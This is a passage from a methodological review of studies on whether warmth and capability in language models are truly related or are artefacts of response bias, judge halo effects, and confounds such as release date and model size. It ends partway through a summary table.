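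Bias can also make a scale look reliable. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 scales and tasks, including questionnaires about risk and choices between lotteries. When few or no items were reversed, a model's answers to different items agreed closely, which researchers usually take as a sign that a scale measures a single trait. On balanced scales and tasks, this agreement fell to about zero. The correlation between the share of reversed items and the agreement between items was −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people.

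These figures describe differences between models, not the level of a trait in any one of them. If training had made every model equally agreeable, bias would explain nearly all the remaining differences in scores, but there would also be no variation in agreeableness for capability to correlate with. The questionnaire may be the wrong instrument, since statements such as "I like to go to parties" make little sense for a language model. Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that models have no dispositions at all.

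### How bias could imitate a link with capability

More capable models seem to have somewhat less response bias. Among the 46 open models, bias tended to be smaller in models with more parameters, but the correlations were weak (−0.14 to −0.25, depending on the trait) and none was significant. The ten proprietary models, which are the most capable in the sample, had less bias than the open ones, and the difference was significant for agreeableness and neuroticism.

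This could create a false link between capability and agreeableness, the questionnaire trait closest to warmth. If a share p of the statements are reversed, and the researcher flips those answers before averaging, the score is

θ + (1 − 2p)b.

Bias cancels only when p is one half. In a hypothetical example, weak and strong models are equally agreeable (θ = 3.5), but weak models have a bias of −0.8 and strong models −0.2.

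| Statements in the scale | Weak models' score | Strong models' score |
|---|---|---|
| All forward | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| All reversed | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Half of each | 3.5 | 3.5 |

With only forward statements, the more capable models look more agreeable. With only reversed ones, they look less agreeable.

A false link of this kind requires weaker models to be biased mostly in one direction. If half of the weak models had a bias of +0.8 and the other half −0.8, their average would be 3.5 on every version of the scale. Their scores would be more scattered than those of the strong models, but capability would not correlate with agreeableness. Meyer and colleagues found biases on both sides of zero, but they compared model size with the absolute bias, which doesn't show whether small models are mostly biased in one direction.

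Even a modest correlation between capability and bias would matter, because bias makes up so much of the variance in scores, about 0.805 of it for agreeableness. Suppose capability correlates at 0.3 with bias and not at all with the trait. Ignoring noise, an all-forward agreeableness scale would then correlate with capability at 0.3 × √0.805 = 0.27. If capability instead correlated at 0.6 with the trait and not at all with bias, the result would be 0.6 × √0.195 = 0.26. A researcher with only forward statements couldn't distinguish a false link from a strong real one. This is a concern for any study that correlates questionnaire scores with performance, as *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) does for the Big Five.

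Reversed statements also don't protect against flattering self-descriptions. A model that describes itself as an ideal assistant will accept the kind statements and reject the unkind ones, as an agreeable respondent would. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) cites earlier work in which models gave more socially desirable answers when they could infer that they were being evaluated, and the effect was larger in more capable models. Scores on a perfectly balanced agreeableness scale could therefore still rise with capability for reasons that have little to do with how a model treats its users.

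### Stable answers

Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) report in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* that models have stable psychological profiles. They gave 22 models 11 psychological questionnaires in Russian, repeating each one three times at each of several temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Scores on two broad personality questionnaires hardly changed, while scores for depression and anxiety varied more. For half of the models, the typical variation was no more than 20 per cent of the average score.

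This is evidence that the answers are not random, and it extends beyond the English-language tests that most studies use. But a response bias can be as stable as a trait. A model that answers "4" to every statement gets the same profile each time, and Meyer and colleagues found that models' biases were stable in direction and size. Each model in the Russian study also received a whole questionnaire at once, so it could keep its later answers consistent with its earlier ones.

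The contrast between personality and symptom scales may partly come from the measure of variation, which divides the standard deviation by the mean. A standard deviation of 5 points gives a variation of 8 per cent on a scale with a mean of 60, but 100 per cent on a scale with a mean of 5. Some of the most variable symptom scales had very low means, although Fedorinina and colleagues argue that this does not fully explain the variation.

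Fedorinina and colleagues use "psychological profile" only as shorthand for patterns of answers, and do not claim that models have traits in the human sense. In a pilot with 15 people, they found that chatbots with memory gave answers related to those of their regular users. If larger studies confirm this, a chatbot's apparent agreeableness may depend partly on who has been using it.

### What models report and what they do

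The poor results of questionnaires might be due to the use of human traits. Contreras tested this with 300 new questions about things that language models actually do, such as adding disclaimers, refusing harmless requests and agreeing with users. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every question 30 times. A factor analysis of 240 of the questions produced five factors:

- responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request)
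- deference (staying within the request and withholding judgment)
- boldness
- guardedness (caution and refusal of ambiguous requests)
- verbosity.

The models' scores were very stable between sets of runs, with correlations of at least 0.965. To see whether the scores matched behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. Three AI judges rated all the replies, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The table shows how the average scores correlated across the 25 models.

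| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

Models' self-reports hardly predicted how people rated them. The average correlation was 0.09, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.18. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average. Noise in the human ratings limits how high these correlations could be, but only to between 0.55 and 0.78, so it doesn't explain values near zero on its own.

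Agreement between people and AI judges was much better but uneven. It was highest for guardedness, where a refusal is easy to recognise, and lowest for deference, where the correlation was 0.25. With 25 models, that is compatible with no agreement. An AI judge may therefore be a reasonable substitute for human raters on some qualities but not on others.

For responsiveness, the models' self-reports agreed much more with the AI judges than with people (p = 0.04), and controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks didn't remove the association. Models and AI judges may share an idea of what a good assistant is like. If so, a researcher who checked self-reported warmth only against an AI judge could find convincing agreement without having measured what users perceive. But this is one test among several, and Contreras treats the result as suggestive.

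Contreras wrote questions on 12 topics, including warmth and rapport, but warmth and rapport did not emerge as a separate factor. The nearest factor, responsiveness, draws on 11 of the 12 topics, so it probably mixes warmth with usefulness, as ratings of helpfulness do. The study shows that self-reports are not a good way to measure warmth, but it did not measure capability, so it can't show whether more capable models are warmer.

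### Traits in the work of agents

The people and the AI judges could agree about the replies only because the models behaved differently. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, looked for lasting differences of this kind in records of agents, without using questionnaires or personality ratings. Agents are models that carry out tasks step by step with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The researchers sampled 27,803 of 345,667 records, covering 80 models and 12 kinds of task.

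They began with 318 features of the agents' actions and language, from how often an agent returns to planning to which pronouns it uses. After adjusting for the task and for the software around the model, they kept a feature only if it passed three tests:

- Averages from two random halves of a model's runs on a task had to agree, with a corrected correlation of at least 0.7.
- Differences between models had to carry over from task to task, with an average correlation of at least 0.3.
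- The choice of model had to explain at least 10 per cent of the variance.

Seventy-nine features passed, but the last two thresholds are fairly low, so a model's behaviour can still vary a lot between runs and tasks. These features still come closer to the definition of a trait than a questionnaire score does.

Factor analysis reduced the 79 features to six traits, and Zhao and colleagues call the one nearest to warmth "responsible". Models score high on it if they use words such as "we", "you", "please" and "thanks", and low if they often write "I" and "actually". Across models, this trait correlated with task success at −0.31. With about 80 models, the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly −0.50 to −0.10. Because word counts define the trait, a halo effect is unlikely to explain the result.

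Release date might explain the result, though. Newer models scored much lower on the trait, with a correlation of −0.68. If the correlation between release date and success rate is 0.46, release date accounts for the whole result, because −0.68 × 0.46 = −0.31. If it is 0.6, the correlation among models of the same age would be slightly positive, at about 0.17. Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to training for agent work, which they think rewards terse execution over a conversational style. In that case, the decline would result from developers' training choices rather than from greater capability.

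The trait may also differ from the warmth users perceive. The word counts include the agents' written reasoning as well as their messages. A model that writes "Actually, I should check the other file" while reasoning lowers its score, even if its message to the user is friendly. Newer models often reason at length before acting, which could produce some of the decline.

The measure of success may also be skewed, because Zhao and colleagues balanced successful and failed runs where possible when they drew their sample. If they calculated success rates from these runs, a model that usually succeeds would look closer to average than it is, and the true correlation between friendliness and capability could be quite different. The study is still good evidence that models have lasting differences in manner, but only weak evidence that friendlier models are less capable.

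It also supports Contreras's conclusion about self-reports. Models that described themselves as more agreeable tended to score slightly lower on the "responsible" trait, though the correlation (−0.20) was not significant.

### Three factors in safety tests

Safety benchmarks also reveal differences in models' behaviour that no single quality explains. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. Most reward a model for refusing harmful requests, one rewards it for answering harmless requests that look harmful, and another tests common misconceptions.

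Item response theory, the family of methods that includes Sunkavalli's Rasch model, estimates a model's level on a benchmark while allowing for differences between questions. The probability that a model gives the desired response is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(t − d)),

where t is the model's level, d is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates models. If a = 2, a model one unit above the difficulty gives the desired response 88 per cent of the time, and a model one unit below it does so 12 per cent of the time.

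Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a level for each model on each benchmark and applied factor analysis to the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47 per cent of the variance and three explained 77 per cent. They used three factors, which they named "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm", although one of their statistical checks supported using two.

Refusal strictness and truthfulness correlated at only 0.01, so how readily a model refuses barely predicts how well it avoids common misconceptions. The method allowed factors to correlate, and strictness did correlate at 0.65 with contextual harm, so the near-zero figure was not built into the method.

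The study did not test warmth or general capability. Truthfulness is probably close to capability, as the results in *Safetywashing* suggest. If frequent refusals make a model seem cold, the 0.01 would suggest that this kind of coldness has little to do with accuracy. But a model can refuse kindly, and nobody rated how the refusals came across.

An overall score can also hide opposing tendencies. In these benchmarks, models that did well on two of the refusal tests tended to do badly on the test of harmless requests, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. An overall warmth score could have the same problem if it combined, for example, expressions of sympathy with respect for the user's decisions.

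### Training one trait and measuring the others

Traits can also be linked within a model, so that changing one changes another. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured these links for 24 traits in three models, two of them versions of the same Qwen model. They strengthened one trait at a time through a system prompt, examples in the prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, then had an AI judge score the altered model on all 24 traits.

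The factor analysis used 19 of the traits and treated each altered version of a model as a separate individual, which gave 73 to 89 individuals per model. It produced much the same three factors in all three models. The table shows some of the average loadings, which here are correlations between a trait and a factor.

| First factor | Second factor | Third factor |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissism, 0.86 | Agreeableness, 0.88 | Honesty and humility, 0.92 |
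| Risk affinity, 0.83 | Caring about the user, 0.83 | Cooperation, 0.78 |
| Power-seeking, 0.81 | Punitiveness, −0.68 | Rule-based ethics, 0.75 |
| Sycophancy, 0.73 | Spitefulness, −0.44 | |

Sycophancy fell under the same factor as narcissism and power-seeking, while agreeableness and caring about the user formed a separate factor. This fits the finding in *FIGS* that models could become less sycophantic without becoming colder.

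This separation doesn't show how strongly sycophancy and care are related overall, because the method forces the three factors to be uncorrelated. The table of results gives only each trait's largest loading, and sycophancy may have a smaller one on the second factor. The result is therefore compatible with the finding that warmth training can increase sycophancy. A single AI judge scored every trait, so a halo effect could account for some of the grouping.

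The links also depended on the training method used to change a trait. After fine-tuning, the side effects in one model predicted those in the other two fairly well (0.71), but side effects from reinforcement learning predicted those from fine-tuning less well (0.42). Surprisingly, fine-tuning for cooperation made models less agreeable, less caring and more willing to help with harmful requests.

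Part of the change was unrelated to the intended trait. When Hunter and colleagues trained the Qwen chat model on examples chosen to teach no particular trait, its score for caring about the user fell by 0.34 on a standardised scale. Shi and colleagues' control models also became less empathetic. If a model becomes slightly less warm after fine-tuning, it may just have lost some of the manner its developer had trained into it.

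Hunter and colleagues did not test mathematics, code or factual knowledge, so their results show which dispositions change together in a model, but not whether any of them changes with its capability.

### Warmth and competence inside a model

Two further projects found separate dimensions for warmth and competence inside models. The first, *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026), examined how a model represents 385 traits internally. The main dimension, which accounts for 37 per cent of the variance, separates traits such as ignorant from traits such as knowledgeable. The second dimension accounts for 22 per cent and concerns interpersonal warmth.

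The method, principal component analysis, always produces uncorrelated dimensions, so its results don't show that the model treats warmth and competence as unrelated. If two traits with equal variance correlated at 0.8, the first component would be their sum and the second their difference, and these would still be uncorrelated. The dimensions also describe how the model represents personality in general, not how warm or capable the model itself is.

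*Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), a draft with some experiments unfinished, is closer to a study of behaviour. It describes 134 add-ons for a small Qwen model, each a limited set of extra weights trained to give the model one trait, such as "warm", "rude" or "efficient". A factor analysis of these weights found five factors, including one for warmth and one for competence.

This analysis allowed the factors to correlate, but the largest correlation between any two was only 0.28, according to *The exact Gram, the factor analysis, and the controls*, a page on the project's methods. The project's page for the add-on *Warm* lists loadings of 0.48 on the warmth factor and −0.02 on the competence factor.

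"Competence" here, however, concerns whether a model seems organised and careful, not whether its answers are right, because the factor most resembles conscientiousness. Some of the separation was also built into the data. A hundred of the adjectives came from a standard list in which each word marks one of the Big Five traits, and another language model wrote the training examples to match the words. Scrambling which replies counted as good examples of a trait made the factors disappear. The structure therefore depends on how the examples portray warm or efficient characters, and the same model might show a different structure with other examples.

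The draft also reports a result that agrees with Meyer and colleagues. On a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, the original Qwen model agreed with almost every item, and across the add-ons this tendency to agree predicted the neuroticism score at 0.72. A test based on everyday scenarios did much better. Its agreeableness score correlated at 0.82 with the add-ons' position on the warmth factor, so at least in this model, such a test could detect a difference in warmth produced by training.

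## Which tests separate a shared capacity from a measurement artefact?

A shared capacity and a measurement artefact would produce different patterns of results, so several tests together can tell them apart, though no single test can. The most useful tests measure both warmth and capability in more than one way, vary the tone and correctness of replies separately, or train a model to change one quality and check whether the other changes too. No published study seems to have combined these tests.

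### Two qualities, two methods

The standard test is the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which Campbell and Fiske introduced in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). They argued that every score reflects both a quality and the method used to measure it. If a researcher measures two qualities by the same method, the scores may correlate because of the qualities or because of the method. To separate these explanations, the researcher measures at least two qualities, each by at least two methods that are as different as possible, and compares all the correlations.

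Suppose an AI judge rates many models for warmth and capability. Users also vote on which of two models is friendlier after conversations with no factual questions, and a test with an answer key measures capability. The table gives invented correlations under two explanations. In the "halo effect" column, warmth and capability are unrelated, but the judge's general impression of each model affects both ratings. In the "shared capacity" column, the true correlation between warmth and capability is 0.8, and the scores contain only random error.

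| Pair of scores (invented numbers) | Halo effect | Shared capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's warmth, judge's competence | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Judge's warmth, users' votes | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Judge's competence, answer key | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Judge's warmth, answer key | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Judge's competence, users' votes | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Users' votes, answer key | 0.00 | 0.68 |

A study that used only the judge would find a correlation of 0.67 under either explanation. The last three rows distinguish the explanations, because the two scores there measure different qualities by different methods. Those correlations should be near zero if the cause is a halo effect confined to the judge, and should stay high if it is a shared capacity.

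Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. First, measures of the same quality by different methods should clearly correlate. That correlation should also be higher than the correlation between different qualities measured by different methods (the second requirement) or by the same method (the third). Fourth, the qualities should correlate in the same pattern whatever the method, which takes at least three qualities to check. In the "halo effect" column, 0.52 and 0.55 meet the first two requirements but fail the third, because they are lower than the 0.67 correlation between the judge's ratings of different qualities. This failure shows that the method has a strong effect, but it doesn't make the judge's ratings worthless, since Campbell and Fiske thought it was typical of psychological tests.

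Campbell and Fiske also discuss a real case that resembles the problem with language models. Mayo (1956) had peer ratings of 166 people's intelligence and effort, along with objective measures of both. The two ratings correlated at 0.66, while the two objective measures correlated at only 0.10. Rated intelligence correlated at 0.46 with objective intelligence, but it correlated just as strongly with objective effort. The peers seem to have rated people as more intelligent if they worked hard.

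The matrix can also show that a supposedly separate quality is not distinct. In a 1936 study, parts of a social intelligence test correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, no more strongly than with parts of a general mental test. The first version of EQ-Bench has a similar problem, since its scores correlated much more strongly with those on a knowledge exam than with those on another test of emotional skill.

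A correlation that holds across methods may still not reflect a shared capacity. Release dates, developers' budgets and the choice of models affect capability and warmth scores alike, whatever the method. Two methods may also share a bias, as when people and AI judges both favour long replies.

### The matrix applied to language models

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applies three of the four requirements to models that play users with assigned personalities. It measures six personality facets in three ways, giving 360 tests. Measures of the same facet correlated significantly in 99 per cent of the tests, but only 68 per cent met all three requirements. Agreement between two measures is therefore weak evidence by itself. Respectfulness, which personality questionnaires usually count as part of agreeableness, passed every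 test, while intellectual curiosity and creative imagination often failed. This is mildly encouraging for warmth, though an assigned personality is probably easier to detect than a model's usual manner.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. For the tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they examined whether two benchmarks ranked models more similarly if they had the same topic or the same kind of scoring. The kind of scoring had the larger effect. The use of an AI judge strongly predicted similar rankings (a coefficient of 0.53), and once the regression included it, a shared topic no longer predicted them (−0.06).

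Topic and scoring method overlap in these benchmarks, so the regression can't fully separate them. But one multiple-choice refusal test ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the refusal tests scored by AI judges. Desai and colleagues also found that a common social bias test agreed better with reasoning tests than with other bias tests.

If these results extend to warmth, the correlation between warmth and capability could look too low when AI judges score warmth and an answer-key exam measures capability, because the methods are so different, and too high when AI judges score both. Only a design that measures both qualities with both methods would show how large either error is.

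Random error can also distort the matrix, because a noisy score correlates weakly with everything. The usual correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other),

where reliability is the share of a score's variance that is not noise. For example, an observed 0.40 becomes 0.50 if the warmth score has a reliability of 0.64 and the capability score is perfect. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, recommend correcting the whole matrix like this, using several indicators of each quality, and then testing Campbell and Fiske's requirements formally. Their example has 18,047 people, mostly far beyond the reach of research on models, but a researcher can estimate reliability by splitting the test items into halves.

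More ambitious statistical models try to estimate every quality and every method at once. Marsh and colleagues report that the best-known of these models often gives no usable answer, or gives impossible ones such as negative variances, even on data simulated to fit it. They also object to treating differences between methods as mere error. The disagreement between specialists and patients over the warmth of a wrong medical answer is a good example of why.

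### Crossing tone with correctness

Scoring capability with an answer key doesn't stop raters from rating correct answers as warmer, which in the earlier example made two unrelated qualities correlate at 0.45. A second panel of raters won't necessarily reveal this bias. If people and an AI judge both rate correct answers as warmer, their warmth ratings will agree with each other and will each correlate at 0.45 with the answer key. The matrix would then appear to show a real link across methods. To detect the bias, researchers have to control what the raters know.

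In a crossed design, each question gets a correct and a wrong answer, each written in a warm and a cold version. The wording stays the same when the answer changes, so friendlier phrasing can't explain a higher warmth rating for the correct answer.

People who rate a reply's warmth should be unable to judge its accuracy, and vice versa. For the warmth ratings, researchers could ask models about the returns policy of a fictional shop. One group of raters wouldn't see the policy, so they couldn't tell which replies were right. A second group would read it first, for comparison. Accuracy raters could see only the answer ("30 days"), without the greeting or sympathy. The table shows invented warmth ratings on a seven-point scale.

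| Reply (invented numbers) | Raters who know the policy | Raters who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, correct | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Warm, wrong | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| Cold, correct | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Cold, wrong | 2.5 | 2.8 |

Raters who know the policy score correct answers as warmer than incorrect ones, by 0.8 points in the warm replies and 0.6 in the cold ones, or 0.7 on average. Among the other raters, correctness makes no difference. We would expect this pattern if correctness leaked into the warmth ratings. If correctness had no effect in either column, that would rule out the leak for replies like these.

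The size of the false correlation depends on how much accuracy varies across the models being compared. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the leak alone would give the models' average warmth ratings a standard deviation of 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.07 points. If the models' real warmth has a standard deviation of 0.3 points and is unrelated to accuracy, the false correlation is 0.07/√(0.3² + 0.07²) = 0.23. If the standard deviation of accuracy is 20 percentage points instead, the false correlation rises to 0.42. The same raters can therefore produce a small false correlation among the leading models and a large one in a sample that includes weak models.

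The crossed design can't show whether capable models write warmer replies, because the researchers wrote the replies themselves. It also can't show which column is right, because that depends on what the model's users know.

### Testing judges by changing one thing

Researchers can test an AI judge in the same way, by editing a text and checking whether the score changes only when it should. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with seven AI judges that assessed whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Some edits changed only the format, word order or style, while others made the claim stronger or broader, for example by deleting "may". Three people decided which edits changed the claim itself, so the test did not depend on another model's opinion.

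At comparable settings, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5 per cent of the edits that shouldn't matter, but changed it on only 31.9 per cent of the edits that should. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56.1 per cent of the edits that should matter. For deleted hedges, the rate across all seven judges was just 21 per cent. Both rates are necessary because a judge that gave every text the same verdict would score 100 per cent on the edits that shouldn't matter and zero on those that should.

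These judges rated overstatement, and warmth may well be easier to notice, but the same method can test warmth judges. Warmer wording should raise only the warmth score, and correcting a date should raise only the accuracy score. If correcting the date also raises the warmth score, the judge has a halo effect. If warmer wording changes neither score, the judge is insensitive to warmth, and a near-zero correlation between warmth and capability would be very weak evidence that the two are unrelated.

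A judge could agree with human votes fairly often without assessing the quality people were voting on, so agreement alone isn't enough to validate it. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors only on surface features such as length and punctuation. In paired comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of questions for chatbots, one such predictor matched 67.4 per cent of the human votes.

### Smaller safeguards

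Scoring each quality in a separate call roughly halved the measured halo in Sunkavalli's essay experiment. A correlation that disappears with separate calls was an artefact of the combined prompt, but one that survives could still come from a halo effect.

Holding the length and format of replies constant removes another source of false correlation, but it is easy to do badly. RewardBench, a set of reply pairs for testing reward models, keeps the preferred reply no longer than the rejected one. Chen and colleagues found that this reversed the length bias, since choosing the shorter reply was right in 59.7 per cent of pairs. RM-Bench, which varies each pair across three levels of style, did better, with surface features predicting its labels only 54.7 per cent of the time. For warmth, researchers could likewise produce short and long versions of every reply and balance them across models.

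Controlling for length can remove some of the warmth being measured if length is part of what makes a reply warm. If a model takes two more sentences to ask how someone's mother is doing, the control may remove those sentences. Padding meant to be neutral isn't always neutral either, as the people in Chen and colleagues' study often disagreed about whether added explanation changed a claim. It is safest to report the correlation with and without the control.

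Another check is to score a control quality that can't depend on capability. Campbell and Fiske advised including qualities that should be unrelated, and Edward Thorndike's ratings of cadets happened to include one, physique. With language models, researchers could sign each reply with a randomly chosen name for the assistant and ask the judge how pleasant the name is. Over many replies, the names would be equally pleasant on average for every model. If the ratings still rose with capability, the judge's impression of the model must have affected them. A correlation of zero would be less conclusive, because a judge can probably rate a name without thinking much about the reply.

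### Adjusting for developer, date and size

None of these checks deals with common causes, such as newer models being both more capable and friendlier. To adjust for release date, researchers can calculate a partial correlation, which estimates how two scores correlate among models of the same age:

(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

Let r be the correlation between warmth and capability, and let a and b be their respective correlations with release date. If r = 0.60, a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, controlling for release date reduces the correlation to 0.12/0.48 = 0.25. Release date would then account for most of the original correlation. A simpler method works for controlling for developer, which is to subtract each developer's average scores from its models' scores and correlate the differences. If the correlation exists only because some companies are better at both capability and tone, it should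 vanish.

Model size is harder to control for because it may be the reason a model has the shared capacity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) examines 19 reasoning and language tasks. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that the number of parameters predicted. Kearns argues against treating size as a mere nuisance, since larger models score higher largely because they are more capable.

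Adjusting for model size can make a real shared capacity look like an artefact. Suppose that greater size improves a model's capacity for working out what people mean, and that this capacity improves both warmth and test scores. If size correlates at 0.9 with the capacity, and the capacity correlates at 0.8 with each score, then warmth and capability correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, entirely because of the shared capacity. Each score correlates with size at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so adjusting for size reduces the correlation between warmth and capability from 0.64 to 0.25. If size determined the capacity completely, the adjustment would reduce that correlation to zero, even though the shared capacity was real.

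The adjusted correlation would look the same whether warmth and capability draw on a shared capacity or the makers of large models spent more on polite replies. A better test compares small and large models that one developer trained with the same data and instructions about tone. If warmth rises with size among those models, a difference in spending on tone can't be the reason.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison across 15 models from Alibaba's Qwen family in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* Scores for emotional support correlated at 0.57 with the number of parameters and at 0.80 with the model's generation, and within a generation the scores levelled off as models got larger. But a new generation changes both capability and manners, so adjusting for generation could also remove part of a real link between capability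 and warmth.

Adjusting for some variables can create a correlation between warmth and capability. Suppose the two are unrelated, but each makes a model more popular and has a correlation of 0.5 with popularity. Among equally popular models, warmth and capability will then correlate at −0.33, because a colder model needs to be more capable to attract as many users. Researchers should not adjust for popularity, or for any overall rating that depends on both qualities.

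### How much a few dozen models can show

Most comparisons between models include too few of them for a precise correlation. The usual 95 per cent interval comes from Fisher's transformation. For n independent models, it is

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with limits z ± 1.96/√(n − 3),

after which the limits have to be converted back to correlations. With r = 0.40 and 12 models, the interval runs from −0.23 to 0.79. With 100 models, it runs from 0.22 to 0.55. The correlation of −0.68 over eleven models in *BrokenMath* has an interval from −0.91 to −0.14, so it is probably negative but could be anything from very strong to very weak.

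Even these intervals are too narrow when the models are related. Three sizes of one model, trained on the same data, don't provide three independent pieces of evidence. If models come in families of m, and members of a family correlate at f in warmth and g in capability, the effective number of models is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)fg).

With 100 models in ten families of ten, and f = g = 0.8, this gives an effective sample size of about 15. The interval around a correlation of 0.40 then runs from −0.15 to 0.76, which is not much narrower than the interval for the 12 independent models. A study therefore benefits more from adding families than from adding versions of GPT or Qwen. Desai and colleagues account for the similarity within families by resampling whole families instead of single models when they calculate uncertainty.

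### More judges, not only more questions

A warmth score can also be imprecise because judges disagree about particular models. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 AI judgments and found that more test questions can't fix this. If s² is the variance of the real differences between models, and d² is the variance of judges' disagreements about particular models, the highest reliability that k judges can reach is

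s² / (s² + d²/k),

however many questions they mark. With one current judge and a general 0-to-5 rubric on MT-Bench, the limit was 0.80. By the formula, three such judges would raise it to 0.92. When the judges chose the better of two replies instead of scoring each, the limit for one judge was 0.99.

In pairwise comparisons, a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first, so researchers need to show every pair in both orders. Anand also found that judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family, so three judges from one developer are a poor substitute for three from different developers. His judges rated general quality, and they might agree less about warmth.

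### When people disagree about warmth

Human ratings are a limited check on a warmth measure because raters don't agree very well with each other. Huang and colleagues put the correlation between human raters of emotional support at about 0.45. They therefore looked for ways to validate an AI-judged measure without treating human ratings as the correct answer, and tested the measure on 49 models from eight families.

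The study used three checks: whether judges from different developers rank the models similarly, whether the main findings recur with other judges, and whether the measure reproduces a known capability ranking of older and newer models. Individually, the five judges agreed moderately well (0.47 to 0.63). But on real conversations between people, the judges' scores correlated at only about 0.40 with the participants' own ratings, and a statistic that handles tied ratings better gave 0.15.

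The first two checks use the same judges, so neither would detect a bias those judges share. The third is misleading on the question of warmth and capability, because a warmth measure accepted for ranking capable models higher would have the correlation built into it.

Huang and colleagues also ran a more suitable check, which tested whether the measure ranked artificial examples, built to behave in known ways, as theory predicted. Of the 16 predictions, 13 held. For warmth, researchers could train one version of a model to be kind and another to be curt, confirm with a few hundred users that the difference is noticeable, and require any new measure to detect it. Users may disagree a lot about a single reply, but their average ratings can still differ clearly between the two versions.

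### Changing one quality by training

Every test so far either compares models as they are or examines the raters. An intervention changes a model's capability or warmth to test whether the other changes too, which rules out common causes and selection.

Huang and colleagues first compared three reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same developers. The reasoning models scored about two to three points lower on a ten-point scale for holding back advice when someone only wants to be heard, so reasoning seemed to make models worse listeners. The researchers withdrew that conclusion after switching reasoning on and off in 11 models. The average change was +0.17, with an interval from −0.17 to +0.57, and none of the models became significantly worse.

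An intervention can also show whether a capable model that seems cold lacks an ability or just doesn't use it. GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 on holding back advice, while the average over nine qualities fell by only 0.32. When GPT-5 was told to listen and not advise unless asked, its score on holding back advice rose by 3.46 points, which shows that it had the ability. Two judges from other developers also found a rise, but of only 1.67 and 1.50 points, so the size of the effect depended heavily on the judge.

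A test of an intervention should measure the outcome in several different ways. In the warmth-training experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, the warm version of Llama-70B lost between 4.2 and 11.5 points of accuracy in each of twelve combinations of personal remark and stated belief. This is good evidence that the loss is not due to one particular wording. But all twelve results come from the same questions and marking, so in Campbell and Fiske's terms they show reliability more than validity. A multiple-choice exam and a check of the bare answers would be more independent measures, and the exam results did differ.

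One test is to train a model to be more capable, say at mathematics and code, without changing the tone of its training examples. If capability makes replies warmer, warmth should rise on every measure, including ratings by people who can't tell which answers are right. If raters merely reward correct answers, warmth ratings should rise only among people who can tell. If the correlation across models comes from budgets, dates or selection, warmth shouldn't change.

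A shared capacity is harder to test for, because training in mathematics might not improve it. Researchers would have to impair the capacity itself, for example by training a model to misread what people in stories know and want. If the capacity is shared, warmth and performance on word problems about people should both fall, while performance on bare arithmetic should not change. If arithmetic gets worse too, the training has probably damaged the model in general.

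All such experiments need a control that receives the same amount of training with no intended change, like the one Shi and colleagues used.

### A complete study

A study that combined these tests could begin with three models from each of 20 families, including cheap companion apps and blunt models that rarely appear on leaderboards. If family members are as similar as in the example above, these 60 models would provide about as much information as 26 independent ones. A correlation of 0.40 would then have an interval from 0.02 to 0.68, which barely excludes zero.

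The researchers would measure capability with an exam that has an answer key and with computer-checkable programming tasks. They would also collect competence ratings to see how far these differ from the objective scores. For warmth, users would compare unnamed models in pairs, in both orders, after conversations about personal matters with no checkable facts. Each person in a second group would talk to one model and rate it. AI judges from at least three developers would score the same conversations in separate calls. No judge would score its own developer's models, a rule Contreras also used.

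The same raters and judges would score the crossed replies about the fictional shop, and the judges would rate the random names as a control. The researchers would take one model from each of six families and train five versions of each: warmer, colder, more capable, impaired in its understanding of people, and a control with no intended change. Before collecting any data, they would decide on the analysis, including which variables to adjust for as common causes and how large a correlation has to be to matter.

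| Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Warmth and capability correlate only when the same judge scores both | Halo effect |
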